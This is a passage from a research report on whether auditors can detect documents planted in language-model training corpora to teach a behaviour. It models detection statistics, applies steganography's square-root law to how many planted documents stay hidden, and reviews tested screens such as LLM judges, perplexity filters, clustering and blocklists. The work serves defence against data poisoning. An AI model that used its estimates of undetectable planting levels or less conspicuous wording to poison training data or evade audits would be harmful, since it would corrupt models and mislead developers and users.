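A screen that flags 38 per cent of clean text is enough to detect 10,000 planted documents among a million, but detecting ten requires a screen that makes almost no mistakes. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the alarm works in corpora of up to about 260 documents when 10 are planted, 250,000 when 250 are planted, and 400 million when 10,000 are planted. Whether an audit can detect the number of documents a model needs for learning therefore depends heavily on which learning experiment is used to estimate that number. The 10,000 documents per false claim that Sutradhar and Roger used would be detectable in most finetuning sets, while the 250 that Souly and colleagues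 used would be hard to detect in any pretraining corpus.

With ten planted documents, the usual order of difficulty also reverses, and a half-correct list is easier to get than an alarm. A screen that flags five planted and five clean documents gives a half-correct list. But a clean corpus that averages five flags will produce ten or more about 3 per cent of the time, and the alarm would go off in only a little over half of the corpora with planted documents. The two requirements are equally hard to meet when *kh* is about 6, or around 12 planted documents at this hit rate. With fewer planted documents, the auditor learns more from reading the flagged documents than from counting them.

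### How well the auditor must know the clean flag rate

In every alarm row for *k* = 250, there are 125 planted flags on top of about 2,500 clean ones, an excess of 5 per cent. If the auditor believes that the screen flags 0.25 per cent of clean documents when the true figure is 0.2625 per cent, a clean corpus of a million documents will show the same excess, and the test will raise a false alarm about 80 per cent of the time. Underestimating the clean rate by even 1 per cent of its value raises the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 13 per cent. Overestimating it hides planted documents. A screen good enough to produce a half-correct list tolerates much larger errors, because the clean rate would have to be wrong by a factor of two to produce as many extra flags as the planted documents do.

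A larger corpus does not average this error away. Suppose a screen flags about 1 per cent of clean documents, but the auditor is unsure of that rate by one part in 20. In a billion documents, the screen will flag 10 million clean ones, give or take 500,000. If it also flags half of all planted documents, a million of them would add 500,000 flags, only matching that uncertainty. If chance were the only source of variation, about 16,000 planted documents would be enough for detection.

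Auditors rarely know the clean rate to within 5 per cent, partly because the mix of sources changes. Suppose news about AI makes up 1 per cent of a corpus, and a screen flags it six times as often as other text. If that share rises to 2 per cent in the next crawl, the overall flag rate rises by about 5 per cent even with no planted text.

A trusted clean sample would help, but it has to be large. When the auditor estimates the clean rate from *n*₀ trusted documents, the required *k* rises by a factor of √(1 + *n*/*n*₀). This factor is 1.4 when the trusted sample is as large as the corpus and 3.3 when it is a tenth as large. The sample also has to match the corpus. In six of the setups that Shihab and colleagues tested, the texts a model was trained on and those it was not trained on came from different corpora. A classifier given only the text, with no access to the model, could tell the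 two pools apart almost perfectly. In later tests the researchers solved this by splitting one corpus at random. An auditor can't do that with a suspect corpus, because the planted documents would end up in both halves.

The alternative is to estimate the clean distribution from the suspect corpus itself. Statisticians call this estimate an empirical null. The idea comes from genetics, where researchers run thousands of tests at once. Each test gives a z-value, which should follow N(0, 1) when there is no effect. Efron (2004) plotted 444 z-values from a study of drug mutations, and the central peak was close to a normal curve with mean −0.35 and standard deviation 1.20. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) gives an HIV dataset where the standard deviation was only 0.75, and *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* analyses gene data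 where it was 1.33. A cutoff that would flag 0.25 per cent of clean cases under N(0, 1) would flag about 0.42 per cent in the first dataset, under 0.01 per cent in the second and 1.8 per cent in the third.

*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) lists reasons for such mismatches. One is unobserved covariates, which widen the distribution. For an auditor, these could be a document's language, genre or length. Another is correlation, which is common in web text and can make the distribution much wider or narrower even when each value follows N(0, 1) exactly. If the clean documents that were flagged came in groups of ten near-copies, the standard deviation of their number would be √10 times as large, and the audit would need about 790 planted documents instead of 250.

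*False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (Roquain and Verzelen, 2019) shows how much an auditor can learn about the clean distribution from contaminated data when the clean scores follow a bell curve of unknown mean and width and the planted scores can take any value. Its benchmark is a standard procedure for controlling the false discovery rate, applied with the true clean distribution. An auditor who has to estimate that distribution can match the benchmark if *k* is well below *n*/log *n*, but not if *k* is well above it. For a million documents, *n*/log *n* is about 72,000, so a few hundred planted documents do not prevent the auditor from robustly estimating the mean and width.

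That result assumes that clean scores follow a bell curve. To get the alarm rate right to within 5 per cent, the auditor needs the standard deviation to within about 0.6 per cent at a million documents and 0.2 per cent at a billion, and a million bell-shaped scores are easily enough for that accuracy. But *Conformalized Multiple Testing* warns that real clean distributions often have heavier tails than a bell curve, and an auditor cannot tell how heavy from the middle of the scores. Roquain and Verzelen mention a weaker assumption that would suit an auditor. If planted documents only raise the scores, and the clean distribution is symmetric, the auditor can use the lower tail to estimate how many clean documents to expect in the upper one. The scores are not symmetric when an LLM judge scores most documents near zero.

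Shihab and colleagues also offer a lower bound on the contaminated share that assumes nothing about the shape of the scores, though it still needs matched clean and contaminated samples. Assuming so little makes the bound weak. With 250 planted documents and a hit rate of one half, it would typically rise above zero only in a corpus of fewer than about 1,600 documents. They report that it never rose above zero in their own tests.

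### Searching only the documents about AI

A planted behaviour description is about an AI system, so the auditor could search only documents about AI systems. Searching only the 9.3 per cent of documents that Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged would raise the tolerable false-positive rate about elevenfold, from 0.25 to 2.7 per cent for a million documents. For a billion documents, the rate would rise from 2.5 to 27 per million.

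This gain may be smaller than it looks, because the strength of the test depends on the number of clean flags, not the number of documents searched. An LLM judge that looks for descriptions of AI behaviour already gives low scores to recipes and football reports. If all 2,500 of its clean flags are on documents about AI, restricting the search to those documents removes none of them, and the test is no stronger. The restriction does remove most of the clean flags for a statistic that measures unusual wording, because such a statistic flags documents on every subject.

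The restriction can also exclude planted documents, such as one that calls a system by an unfamiliar name and never mentions AI. If it keeps a share *c* of the planted documents and a share *s* of the clean flags, the excess is multiplied by *c* and its chance variation by √*s*, so the restriction helps only if *c* is larger than √*s*. When half of the clean flags are on other subjects, the restriction helps if it excludes less than 29 per cent of the planted documents. When a tenth are on other subjects, the limit is 5 per cent.

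The clean flag rate may also become harder to estimate. Writing about AI changes in amount and tone faster than most of the web does, so last year's rate is a less reliable guide for this part of the corpus than for the whole.

### When the planter chooses how unusual the documents look

So far we have assumed that the screen has a fixed hit rate, but a planter may be able to lower it by choosing documents that look less unusual. Research on steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking files, includes a theory of how much someone can hide this way.

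Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, presents a simple version of the square-root law. An image consists of *n* independent pixels, each black or white. An untouched pixel is white with probability *p*, and an altered pixel, which carries part of the message, is white with probability *q*. As *n* grows, a detector that only counts white pixels becomes arbitrarily accurate if the number of altered pixels grows faster than √*n*, and every detector becomes useless if that number grows more slowly than √*n*. Ker's detector becomes the excess-flag test if "white" is read as "flagged", *p* as the false-positive rate and *q* as the hit rate.

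The square root arises because evidence grows with the square of a small change. Altering a share *k*/*n* of the items shifts each item's distribution by an amount proportional to *k*/*n*. The relative entropy between the altered and original distributions, which limits how well any test can tell them apart, is proportional to the square of that shift. Its sum over *n* items is proportional to *k*²/*n*, which stays constant when *k* grows as √*n*.

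The law also holds in less artificial settings. Ker reports a proof for pixels that depend on their neighbours, and *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) found close agreement with the law for four detection methods on files of different sizes. Ker also describes a problem very close to the auditor's, in which someone spreads a message over many files and the detector has to combine weak evidence from all of them. In 2010 Ker listed how to combine this evidence well as an open question.

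A version of the same law applies to radio. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider a sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to detect the transmission. Alice spreads her signal thinly over all *n* symbols rather than concentrating it in a few. If the power of each symbol falls as 1/√*n*, Willie's false-alarm and miss rates add up to almost 1 however good his test is, and about √*n* bits still reach Bob. If Alice tries to send more than that, either Willie detects the transmission or Bob can't decode the message.

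A planter can hide roughly √*n*/*ρ* documents in a corpus of *n*, where *ρ* is the measure of separation between planted and clean scores in the theory of single-document scoring. With *ρ* = 1, which on a bell curve means *μ* = 0.83, that is about 1,000 documents in a corpus of a million and 32,000 in a billion. The number a model needs has stayed near 250 for at least one behaviour, so a planter can hide enough documents once the corpus is large enough. With *ρ* = 1, that takes a corpus of about 60,000 documents.

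The law assumes that the warden knows the background exactly. *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (2026) describes a large literature on ways to undermine this assumption, such as using a friendly jammer whose power varies at random. He, Yan and colleagues (*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, 2016) discuss an earlier result that an uncertain warden lets Alice send at a constant rate, so the amount she can hide grows with *n* rather than √*n*. They object that this result assumes the noise level least favourable to the warden, which Alice can't count on.

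Their own analysis averages over the possible noise levels, and it also applies to flags in a very large corpus. Suppose the true clean flag rate may lie anywhere within about 5 per cent of the auditor's estimate. In the worst case for the auditor, planted flags can stay hidden even if they number nearly 10 per cent of the clean ones. For the auditor's two error rates to add up to at least 0.9 when averaged over the possible clean rates, planted flags can number only about 0.9 per cent of the clean ones. With 10 million clean flags, that is still 93,000 planted ones.

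*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises caution about the square-root law because it depends on which ways of hiding count as realistic. Some models allow slightly more than √*n*, and others allow an amount proportional to *n*. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that steganography allows an amount proportional to *n* because the sender can read and rewrite the cover file. Someone who adds pages to the web has no such control over the rest of the corpus, so the square-root law seems the better guide here.

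### Documents that no test can tell apart

In the extreme case, planted documents are drawn from the same distribution as the clean ones, and no score computed from the text can separate them. If only the distributions of a particular score match, the two error rates of every test on that score still add up to exactly 1, as Shihab and colleagues point out. A larger corpus doesn't help then, but a different score might.

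In steganography this is called a perfect system, and its capacity grows in proportion to *n*. According to Ker, the sender can build one either by knowing the distribution of innocent files exactly or by drawing innocent files until some happen to carry the message. The second method works only for very short messages, and Ker doubts that anyone can know the distribution exactly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* goes further and states that perfect systems for complex media are unlikely ever to exist, because neither side knows the source perfectly.

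Someone planting behaviour descriptions may have an easier task, because they need no hidden code and could copy what people already write about AI systems. If a planted post uses the same words as a sincere blog post saying that some chatbot answers in German, nothing in the text distinguishes the two.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make this argument about images in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. A model trained on the result tended to classify other animals and objects as cats once they had a hat. Every altered picture was plausible, since cats in hats exist. They then showed that unaltered data can also produce what most definitions would count as a backdoor. Adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes models trained on the original ImageNet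 towards the label "tennis ball", and earlier work had found that antlers do the same for "deer" in a smaller dataset.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detection is ill-defined without assumptions about the data or the attack, and that every existing defence makes some. They sort these into four kinds:

- planted examples lie apart from clean ones in the model's internal representation
- the trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch
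- planted examples do not improve accuracy on clean data
- the patterns a model needs all appear in more examples than an attacker can plant

Each assumption fails for some attacks or some datasets. The fourth fails for ordinary data, because models need many patterns that occur in only a few examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the planted pattern is the strongest one in the dataset. Let *g*(*j*) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain pattern when exactly *j* training examples contain it. The pattern's strength at *j* is *g*(*j* + 1) − *g*(*j*), the gain from one more example. A pattern that models learn from few examples is strong, so planted documents would be easier to find if models needed only a few of them to learn the behaviour. If some natural pattern were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better backdoor, and the auditor ought to worry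 about it first. Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. For one small image dataset with a red square in 1 per cent of the pictures, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. This is not feasible for large language models, though the researchers also give an approximation for images that needs less computation.

Their examples show that no general definition separates planted patterns from natural ones. They don't show that a specific search must fail, because an auditor who looks for documents saying that a certain assistant conceals its mistakes has already made an assumption about what was planted.

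### Does a description have to be conspicuous to teach?

Unlike a hat on a cat, a behaviour description has to convey something. Bob can decode a faint signal because he shares a secret codebook with Alice, but a language model in training shares no secret with the planter. An equally capable LLM judge can therefore, in principle, read anything in a document that the model can. If so, making a description vaguer would hide it from the judge but also weaken its effect on what the model learns.

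Under the square-root law, detection depends on the product *kρ*, so making the documents vaguer helps the planter only if it reduces *ρ* by a larger factor than it increases the number of documents needed. On a bell curve, lowering *μ* from 2 to 1 reduces *ρ* from 7.3 to 1.3, so the planter gains if fewer than 5.6 times as many documents are needed.

There is some indirect evidence for a trade-off. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* (unrelated to the 2026 paper with a similar title), varied the number of planted images in the training data of image classifiers. More planted images made the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. With trusted data amounting to 1 per cent of one training set and 2.5 per cent of another, they repaired all the models they tested and lost at most 2 percentage points of accuracy.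 However, they did not vary how obvious each image was, and they looked for backdoors in the trained model instead of the data.

Shihab and colleagues varied the form of the documents. They added 200 benchmark questions, four copies of each, to the training data of a small language model and measured how differently the model then treated these questions and unseen ones. The effect weakened as the documents revealed less, from 1.01 for exact copies to 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for shuffled words, and a value indistinguishable from zero for answers alone. But this measures memory for a text, not the adoption of a behaviour, and the comparison isn't quite fair because only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed quality checks.

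Other results point the opposite way. Varied rewordings are harder to find than identical copies, yet Berglund and colleagues found that they taught a behaviour far better. The archaic bird names and the innocuous-looking text of *Phantom Transfer* changed models without describing any behaviour. In such cases the model learns from a pattern across many documents, and a judge who reads them one at a time may notice nothing. The argument from equal reading ability applies only when a single document states the behaviour, and a planter doesn't always need such a document.

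The most quoted learning count, 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues, comes from conspicuous documents. Each contained several hundred randomly chosen tokens, which almost any measure of unusual wording would pick out. Their *ρ* would be enormous, and an audit could detect a few of them in a corpus of any size. Comparing 250 with the number of inconspicuous documents that a corpus can hide therefore uses two numbers that may never apply to the same documents. Settling the question would take an experiment that makes descriptions gradually less explicit and records, for the same documents, how many the model needs and how a judge scores them.

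### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A developer who can't detect planted documents might still train a model that tolerates them. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how many. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs *m* clean examples to answer a given question correctly. They conjecture that, with a training set of *n* examples, no defence can guarantee the right answer if an attacker can add or remove more than about *n*/*m* examples. The conjecture applies to classification, where the model chooses from a fixed set of labels, and assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data.

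Intuitively, a learner has to look at about *m* examples to understand the task. If one in *m* is planted, any *m* examples will probably include a planted one.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three special cases, but the general statement was still unproved in 2022. In the first case, the learner already knows which examples belong together and only has to match groups to labels. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner must memorise each one. In the third, the examples of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. If the general conjecture is true, a defence called Deep Partition Aggregation is already the best possible up to a constant factor. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. A planted example affects only the model trained on its part, so when all the models would otherwise vote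 correctly, an attacker has to reach nearly half of them to change the result.

If a task takes 1,000 documents to learn, a million documents would be enough for 1,000 models, and their vote could withstand up to about 500 planted documents. If the task takes 100,000 documents, because only a few in each 100,000 bear on it, there would be ten models, and five planted documents could spoil the vote. So the facts that the corpus rarely mentions are the easiest to overturn. No clean document describes an invented chatbot, so in that case the corpus contains no right answer to protect.

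The limit *n*/*m* grows with the corpus, while Souly and colleagues found that a constant number of planted documents was enough. These results are compatible because ordinary training is not a defence of this kind. Withstanding 250 planted documents by majority vote would take more than 500 separate models. Splitting the training data from their largest experiment among these models would give each about half a billion tokens, compared with 12 billion for the smallest model in the study.

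Tolerating planted documents is different from detecting them. A vote can return the right answer without revealing that anyone planted anything, and an auditor can be certain that a corpus contains planted documents when the model trained on it has already changed. The reasoning behind the conjecture still relies on indistinguishability. Wang and colleagues consider two possible worlds whose clean data differ slightly and in which the right answers differ. They prove that an attacker can change a small share of a training set from the first world so that it has exactly the same distribution as a clean training set from the second. An auditor who doesn't know which world the data came from therefore can't detect the attack.

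## Screening experiments: how well filters find planted documents

The calculations so far assumed hit rates and false-positive rates. Several research groups have screened datasets in which they knew which items were planted, and have published both rates or enough detail to estimate them. Most of the planted items were demonstrations, and the largest filtering projects looked for a topic instead of planted text. The results are still the best available guide to what an auditor's screen might achieve on behaviour descriptions.

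### LLM judges

Lamerton and Roger tested an LLM judge on the data they had used to make a model loyal to a politician. They mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and chatbots, and drew 100 conversations at random from each mix. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. In the mix with 12.5 per cent planted conversations, 5 of the 7 top-rated conversations were planted, compared with 3 of 5 at 6.25 per cent and 1 of 3 at 3.125 per cent.

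The paper gives only these precisions, but the other rates can be estimated. Together the three samples should have contained about 22 planted conversations and 278 clean ones. The judge gave its top rating to 9 planted conversations, or about 40 per cent, and to 6 clean ones, or about 2 per cent. Each sample had two false flags, so precision fell only because planted conversations became rarer. With such small samples, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 20 to 65 per cent, and the false-positive rate from 1 to 5 per cent.

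In a million documents with 250 planted, a judge with these rates would flag about 100 planted documents and 20,000 clean ones. The number of clean flags typically varies by about 140 by chance, so the excess-flag test could not detect the extra 100. Detection would require about 900 planted documents, even if the auditor knew the clean flag rate exactly.

Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged sample is enough to trigger an investigation, even at the lowest planted share. But at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, nearly nine in ten sets of 100 clean conversations would contain at least one flag, so an auditor who followed this rule would investigate almost every dataset.

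The judge's hit rate of 40 per cent may understate how well it recognised harmful conversations. The original training file included many refusals, which a judge has little reason to flag. The models trained on these mixes almost never acted for the wrong politician, which suggests that the mixes included the refusals too. However, the hit rate for behaviour descriptions could be lower than 40 per cent, because a conversation that encourages political violence is more obviously alarming than "Want German? Talk to Pangolin".

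A judge's detection rate and false-positive rate both depend on what it is told about the planted data. Draganov and colleagues gave one judge, GPT-5.1-mini, no information about what to look for. It read 1,000 samples, listed suspicious themes and then flagged every sample that matched one of them. On a public backdoor dataset whose planted examples contain the odd word "BadMagick", it caught all the planted examples and flagged 6.0 per cent of the others. The researchers attribute those false positives to examples that lacked the trigger but were misaligned anyway, so some were arguably worth finding. On a dataset with nothing planted in it, the judge flagged 7.8 per cent of samples.

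Other judges received a full description of what was planted and how. One flagged every example in a set of facts that leads models to adopt Hitler's persona, but only 0.07 per cent of clean examples. At those rates, an audit could detect about 70 planted documents in a million.

An auditor seldom has such a description but could guess at one. The judge could look first for documents saying that a certain assistant conceals its mistakes, then for documents saying that it favours a certain company, and so on. But each guess adds false flags. A hundred guesses, each with a false-flag rate of 0.07 per cent, could bring the total to 7 per cent, about the rate of the judge that received no description.

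In two further tests, each with 1,035 clean questions, a fully informed judge (GPT-5) caught every planted example and made no false flags. A judge with a true false-positive rate of 0.29 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 1,035 clean questions, yet in a million documents it would make about 2,900 false flags. If a million documents included 250 planted ones, an auditor might want a list that contained all 250 and was at least half correct. To show that a screen is accurate enough to produce that list, the auditor would have to run it on about 12,000 clean documents without a single flag.

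*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) prompts a judge to predict whether finetuning a model on many rows like the one shown would make it drift towards emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow dataset. The judge considers the data's effect instead of its appearance, so in principle it could catch data that looks harmless but is known to have bad effects. The prompt limits the judge to the assistant's response, because "that is what the model learns". A web page has no assistant's response, and a model in pretraining learns from the whole text, so an auditor would have to rewrite the prompt to find behaviour descriptions.

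### Reading a random sample

Lamerton and Roger could test their judge on 100 conversations because planted conversations were common in their mixes. If 250 of a million documents are planted, a random sample of 100 has a 2.5 per cent chance of containing at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor needs to sample about 3*n*/*k* documents, where *n* is the total number of documents and *k* is the number planted. That is 12,000 documents in this example. For the largest corpus used by Souly and colleagues, the auditor would need about three million.

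Those figures assume that the auditor recognises every planted document in the sample. With a judge that catches only 40 per cent of them, the sample must be two and a half times as large. The auditor would then have to score 30,000 documents for a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one planted document, and would also wrongly flag about 600 others.

Sampling works much better on small finetuning sets. If 90 of 1,000 examples are planted, reading 32 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If a careful reader finds nothing planted in 12,000 random documents, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one document in 4,000 is planted, which still allows nearly 250 in a corpus of a million.

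### Perplexity and word counts

Perplexity filters flag words that do not fit the surrounding text. One such filter, ONION, deletes each word of a text in turn and uses the small language model GPT-2 to measure how much more predictable the rest becomes. A rare word inserted as a trigger makes the text harder to predict, so deleting it lowers the perplexity.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, tested ONION on two sets of Chinese–English translations and a set of questions and answers, all with rare words planted as triggers. It caught every planted example, but it also flagged 77 and 85 per cent of the clean translations and 59 per cent of the clean answers. They had set the cutoff at zero, as the ONION paper recommends for unknown data, so ONION flagged any text containing a word whose deletion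 made it even slightly more predictable, and most ordinary sentences contain such a word.

A higher cutoff would reduce the false positives but would not help detect behaviour descriptions, because a fluent description contains no out-of-place words like the random tokens that Souly and colleagues planted.

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and a trusted one. Draganov and colleagues calibrated such a filter to flag 5 per cent of a separate clean dataset. It caught all the "BadMagick" examples with no false positives, and flagged 3.6 per cent of the dataset with nothing planted. When it had a clean version of the suspect data for comparison, it also caught every example in the Hitler set. But it caught none in a planted set about Israeli dishes, where a fully informed LLM judge caught them all.

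How well this filter would work for an auditor depends on the name in the descriptions. If 250 documents describe a chatbot whose name never occurs in the trusted data, the name will stand out, but so will the names of recent products, politicians and footballers. If the chatbot shares its name with an animal, as Pangolin does, 250 extra mentions might not stand out at all.

### Clustering and embeddings

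Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a method that looks for resemblance among the planted examples. It has two stages.

1. A small reference model, trained for the same task, answers each prompt. The method splits the dataset's own answer into sentences and measures how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference answer. An answer becomes suspicious if any of its sentences scores below a cutoff.
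2. The method turns each suspicious answer into a vector of word frequencies, giving more weight to words that few answers use. It groups the vectors into up to ten clusters. It treats the loosest cluster as clean and all the others as planted, because planted answers share a phrase and therefore lie close together.

The paper reports planted shares of 1, 2 and 5 per cent. Its published scores imply that, for two of the three trigger types, these shares applied to each of three separate triggers, so the true totals ranged from 1 to 15 per cent. In the main tests, the method caught between 96 and 99.8 per cent of planted examples, with a false-positive rate of 0.0 per cent. In a further test on 10,000 translations, at the lowest stated share, it caught only 65 per cent of the examples with rare-word triggers.

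Neither stage works well alone. The comparison with the reference model flagged between 11 and 15 per cent of clean translations, and a reference model with 610 million parameters did no better than one with 49 million. Clustering alone flagged no clean examples at stated shares of 2 and 5 per cent, but at 1 per cent it flagged between 23 and 44 per cent of them. The comparison helps clustering by removing most of the clean examples, so the planted ones make up a larger share of what remains.

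That would not be enough to find 250 planted documents in a million. The comparison would leave more than 110,000 clean documents, so the planted ones would make up about 0.2 per cent of what remained, and clustering alone had failed at 1 per cent. The test data was also unusually favourable, since the planted answers all ended in one of a few fixed phrases. Descriptions in varied wording would form a much looser cluster, and a web corpus has far more than ten natural clusters.

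An auditor also can't use the method to determine whether anything is planted. Whenever it finds more than one cluster, it labels all but one as planted, so it flags documents in clean datasets too. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran it on data with nothing planted, it flagged 4.7 per cent of one translation set, 0.04 per cent of the other and 9.4 per cent of the questions and answers. It never flagged more than about 6 per cent of the question-answering data when something was planted, so an auditor couldn't treat a large number of flags as evidence of planting.

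Older methods of this kind come from research on classifiers. Activation clustering (2018) splits the examples of each class into two clusters and flags a cluster as suspect if it is unusually small. Spectral signatures (2018) scores each example by how far it lies along the direction in which its class varies most. SPECTRE (2021) first estimates how clean examples vary, using statistics that a few planted examples cannot distort much. It then looks for directions in which the data vary more than that estimate predicts. All three methods were designed for the internal representations of a model trained on the suspect data, but they also work on vectors from an ordinary embedding model.

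How well these methods work depends on the make-up of the whole dataset. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, planted relabelled images in a collection of handwritten digits and then made nine of the ten digits progressively rarer. When the common digit was twice as frequent as each of the others, activation clustering caught 62 per cent of the planted images and flagged 10 per cent of the clean ones. It caught 32 per cent of the planted images when the common digit was 100 times as frequent, and 0.1 per cent at 200 times. The researchers explain that the most common class dominates the statistics these methods rely on. Web text is also very uneven, but the experiment varied the balance between classes, not the rarity of planted items.

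Draganov and colleagues tried all three methods on finetuning data for language models, along with isolation forest, which flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. They turned each prompt and answer into a vector with a ready-made sentence encoder. For each method, they then removed the flagged examples and trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the remainder. The planted data was meant to give the model a favourite, such as a politician or a country. On average over four such targets, the model named the planted favourite 50 per cent of the time after activation clustering, 63 per cent after spectral signatures, 58 per cent after SPECTRE and 57 per cent after isolation forest. Deleting a tenth of the data at random gave 60 per cent.

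The test was unsuited to these methods because every example in the dataset was planted, leaving no clean majority from which a planted group could differ. Their apparent complete failure is therefore little evidence of how they would perform on a small planted group in a large clean corpus. In that setting, the spectral threshold is already a few hundred planted documents in a million under ideal conditions.

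### Classifiers that filter pretraining data

Developers already run classifiers over whole pretraining corpora to remove unwanted subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered 410 million web documents to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They began with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 relevant papers. They sent any document with two or more of these terms to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents.

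On labelled test documents, the blocklist had a hit rate of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 to 58 per cent, depending on the test set. These figures imply that it flagged 53 to 69 per cent of the innocent test documents. Yet it flagged only 8.42 per cent of the web corpus. The innocent test documents were mostly scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. In the harder test set, a third were web pages that the researchers chose because the blocklist had flagged them. Testing on hard cases can therefore give a false-positive rate many times the rate on the corpus, while easy cases would give one that is too low.

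With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier confirmed so few of the blocklist's flags that the two stages together removed 0.94 per cent of the corpus. If the classifier was right, the blocklist's precision fell from about one correct flag in two in the tests to about one in nine on web text, because relevant documents are much rarer on the web.

O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a cutoff of 0.0105, which removed about 5 per cent of a second, more scientific dataset used late in training, whereas a cutoff of 0.5 removed 2 per cent of it. The classifier reads a long document in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece exceeds the cutoff. Long documents therefore have more chances to be flagged by mistake, so an auditor using such a screen would need separate clean distributions for short and long documents.

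Suppose a screen for behaviour descriptions flagged 0.94 per cent of clean documents. In a corpus of 410 million documents, it would flag nearly four million clean ones, and an alarm would require about 4,900 planted documents even if the screen caught every one.

A developer who only wants to protect the model can delete every document a filter flags without learning which were planted, or whether any were. A filter that catches 98 per cent of 250 planted documents leaves five, fewer than it took to affect a model in any of the training experiments. At the blocklist's flag rate, the developer would delete about 84,000 documents per million. But O'Brien and colleagues measured the 98 per cent on papers from the same collection that had supplied the blocklist's terms, and planted descriptions would not come from a collection the developer already holds. A filter this broad would also delete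 the developer's own descriptions of how its model should behave.

A filter that scores well on test documents does not always do as well on a real corpus. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, had the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate), at 0.96. A much smaller model finetuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

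The ranking reversed when the team filtered real pretraining data and trained models on what was left. Filtering with the small finetuned model alone cut accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent (guessing would give 25). Adding the prompted model as a second step removed the benefit, and the trained models did slightly better on these questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that a prompt cannot capture a definition of harm as well as labelled examples can.

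Even if a high score did carry over, the filter could still flag far more clean documents than planted ones, because planted documents are so rare. If half of the test documents were harmful, an F1 of 0.96 could mean a hit rate of 96 per cent and a false-positive rate of 4 per cent. In a million documents with 250 planted, a filter with those rates would flag 240 planted documents and about 40,000 clean ones.

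One of the six methods uses perplexity in the opposite way from ONION. It compares a base model with a "canary" model trained further on harmful documents, and flags text that the canary predicts much better than the base model does. An auditor could train a canary on behaviour descriptions, and the method would then flag fluent text of that kind instead of strange words. It would presumably also flag the many innocent documents of that kind.

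Chen, Tucker and colleagues experimented only with weapons content, but they suggest a future filter that would closely resemble an audit for behaviour descriptions. It would remove research papers that describe strategies AI systems could use to misbehave, such as deception and sabotage, as well as documents that encourage such behaviour.

### Rates at much lower shares

The lowest share of planted items stated for any of these text tests is 1 per cent. That is 40 times the share when 250 of a million documents are planted, and about 10,000 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus.

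A screen that scores each document by itself, such as an LLM judge, has the same chance of flagging a given document whether one in ten or one in a million is planted, provided that the clean documents are similar. On this basis, the table estimates how many planted documents a corpus of a million would have to contain for each screen to raise an alarm, with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The estimates assume that the auditor knows exactly how often each screen flags clean documents. A dash means that the test has no comparable figure.

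| Screen | Tested by | Planted share in the test | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Planted documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, top rating only | Lamerton and Roger | 3.1 to 12.5% | About 40% | About 2% | 900 |
| LLM judge without a description, "BadMagick" data | Draganov and colleagues | – | 100% | 6.0% | 600 |
| LLM judge with a full description, Hitler data | Draganov and colleagues | – | 100% | 0.07% | 70 |
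| ONION, rare-word triggers | Chen, Zhang and colleagues | 3 to 6% | 100% | 59 to 85% | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Comparison with a reference model | Chen, Zhang and colleagues | 1 to 15% | 98 to 100% | 11 to 15% | 900 to 1,000 |
| Keyword blocklist, biology | O'Brien and colleagues | – | 98% | At most 8.4% on web text | 750 |

Only the judge with a full description could detect 250 planted documents. The other screens produced too many false positives to detect that few, although most of them caught nearly all of their target documents.

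The table leaves out clustering and the spectral methods because their rates depend on how common the planted documents are. A hit rate of 98 per cent when planted documents make up 5 per cent of the data does not indicate the rate at 0.025 per cent, and the tests of clustering alone show that performance can collapse quickly. Word counts also depend on the whole dataset, since a word stands out only if enough documents use it.

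### Text that a judge can read and text that it cannot

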